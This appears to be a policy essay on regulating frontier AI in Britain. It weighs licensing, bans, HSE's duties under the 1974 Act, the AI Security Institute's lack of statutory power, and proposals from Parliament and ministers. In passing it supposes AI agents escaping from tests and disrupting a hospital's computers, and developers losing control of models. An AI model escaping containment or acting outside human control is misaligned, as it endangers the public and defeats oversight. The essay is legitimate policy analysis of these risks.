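A licence is harder to justify by unease alone. The licensing body would need a standard for a safe system, and the doubts of Koessler and colleagues about measuring the risk apply directly to that standard. A licence could also protect established firms from newcomers, and critics suspect that some of those firms want this. The case for a licence would have to rest mostly on evidence of danger, such as agents escaping from tests.

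The case for a general ban is weaker still. HSE considers a ban only when milder options would fail, and Britain has not yet tried independent checks or compulsory reporting. About half of Britons want a pause in development, but the pollsters did not ask whether stricter controls would satisfy them. A narrow ban would be easier to defend. For example, Parliament could forbid developers to let AI systems build their successors without human direction. Firms could still do the work in another way, as they can under the ban on employing under-18s in some lead work, but the AI ban could cost them far more if foreign rivals ignored it.

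### Who would do the weighing in Britain

#### HSE and the 1974 Act

HSE set out its approach to AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it oversees, and AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery. Employers must assess the risks of using AI, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE wants "AI risk" to be "no longer novel", with firms managing it like any other risk. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies and research on how leaving mental work to AI affects people's performance in major hazard industries. These measures would help with a warehouse robot or software that helps run a refinery, but they are not aimed at a developer that loses control of a model.

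The 1974 Act may reach further than these plans. Section 3 requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks that their work creates, and the Science Museum case established that the possibility of danger counts as a risk. Training and testing a model is work, so if a London company's agents escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, that work would have endangered the patients. HSE's statement on AI does not mention section 3, though it refers to "HSE's role to protect people and places".

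This route has limits. The Act covers health and safety, so it could not deal with lost jobs, invasions of privacy or a hacked company whose customers came to no physical harm. Firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most frontier models, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. HSE normally starts from established good practice, and little exists for frontier AI. HSE and the Commission also declined to stretch the Act to cover paid annual leave, and HSE might be just as reluctant to apply it to software.

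#### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models before and after release. It has more relevant expertise than HSE but no statutory power to demand anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

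AISI can also lose access to models without the companies choosing to withdraw it. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining some American models. AISI had resumed its tests by 12 October 2026, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the UK government announced a further £120 million for the institute later that month. The money will pay for more tests, but AISI will still need permission to carry them out.

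Members of the House of Lords tried to change this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI, and one by Lord Birt to create a single regulator, an Office for Cyber Resilience. The government opposed the single-regulator model.

#### Ministers and Parliament

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By October 2026 the government had not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). It had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. No bill on frontier AI accompanied the government's AI update to the Commons on 7 September. The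 government's response to the summer's incidents included a plan for an "agentic AI incident response capability", which Computer Weekly compared to first responders for cyber attacks.

A week after the update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee of MPs and peers was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator with effective enforcement powers.

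According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI when it replied in November, but said it would keep the present arrangements under review. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, caution that a single regulator might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and so impose the same rules on all of them.

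In a speech in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed proposal, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit a release. HSE and ministers divided the work in much the same way over Canvey Island. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator might also help it stay credible, since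 Pidgeon found that the public trusts independent scientists most.

Elected ministers have the standing to weigh public unease against the benefits of AI, but they have a reason to give it little weight. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer compared AI with nuclear power and said that Britain hesitated to regulate for fear of impeding growth. Ministers who promote AI may also find it as hard to seem impartial as the government did over nuclear power. A published limit and an independent regulator would reduce that problem.

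For now, the decision rests with the prime minister and his colleagues. On 30 November Burnham told MPs he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants humans to keep control of AI, developers to report risks and incidents, and independent experts to check their work. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A Cabinet committee meets in private, whereas HSE publishes proposals and invites comments before it recommends a rule. Parliament had not yet passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and no British regulator had a specific power to block the release of a model it considered unsafe.
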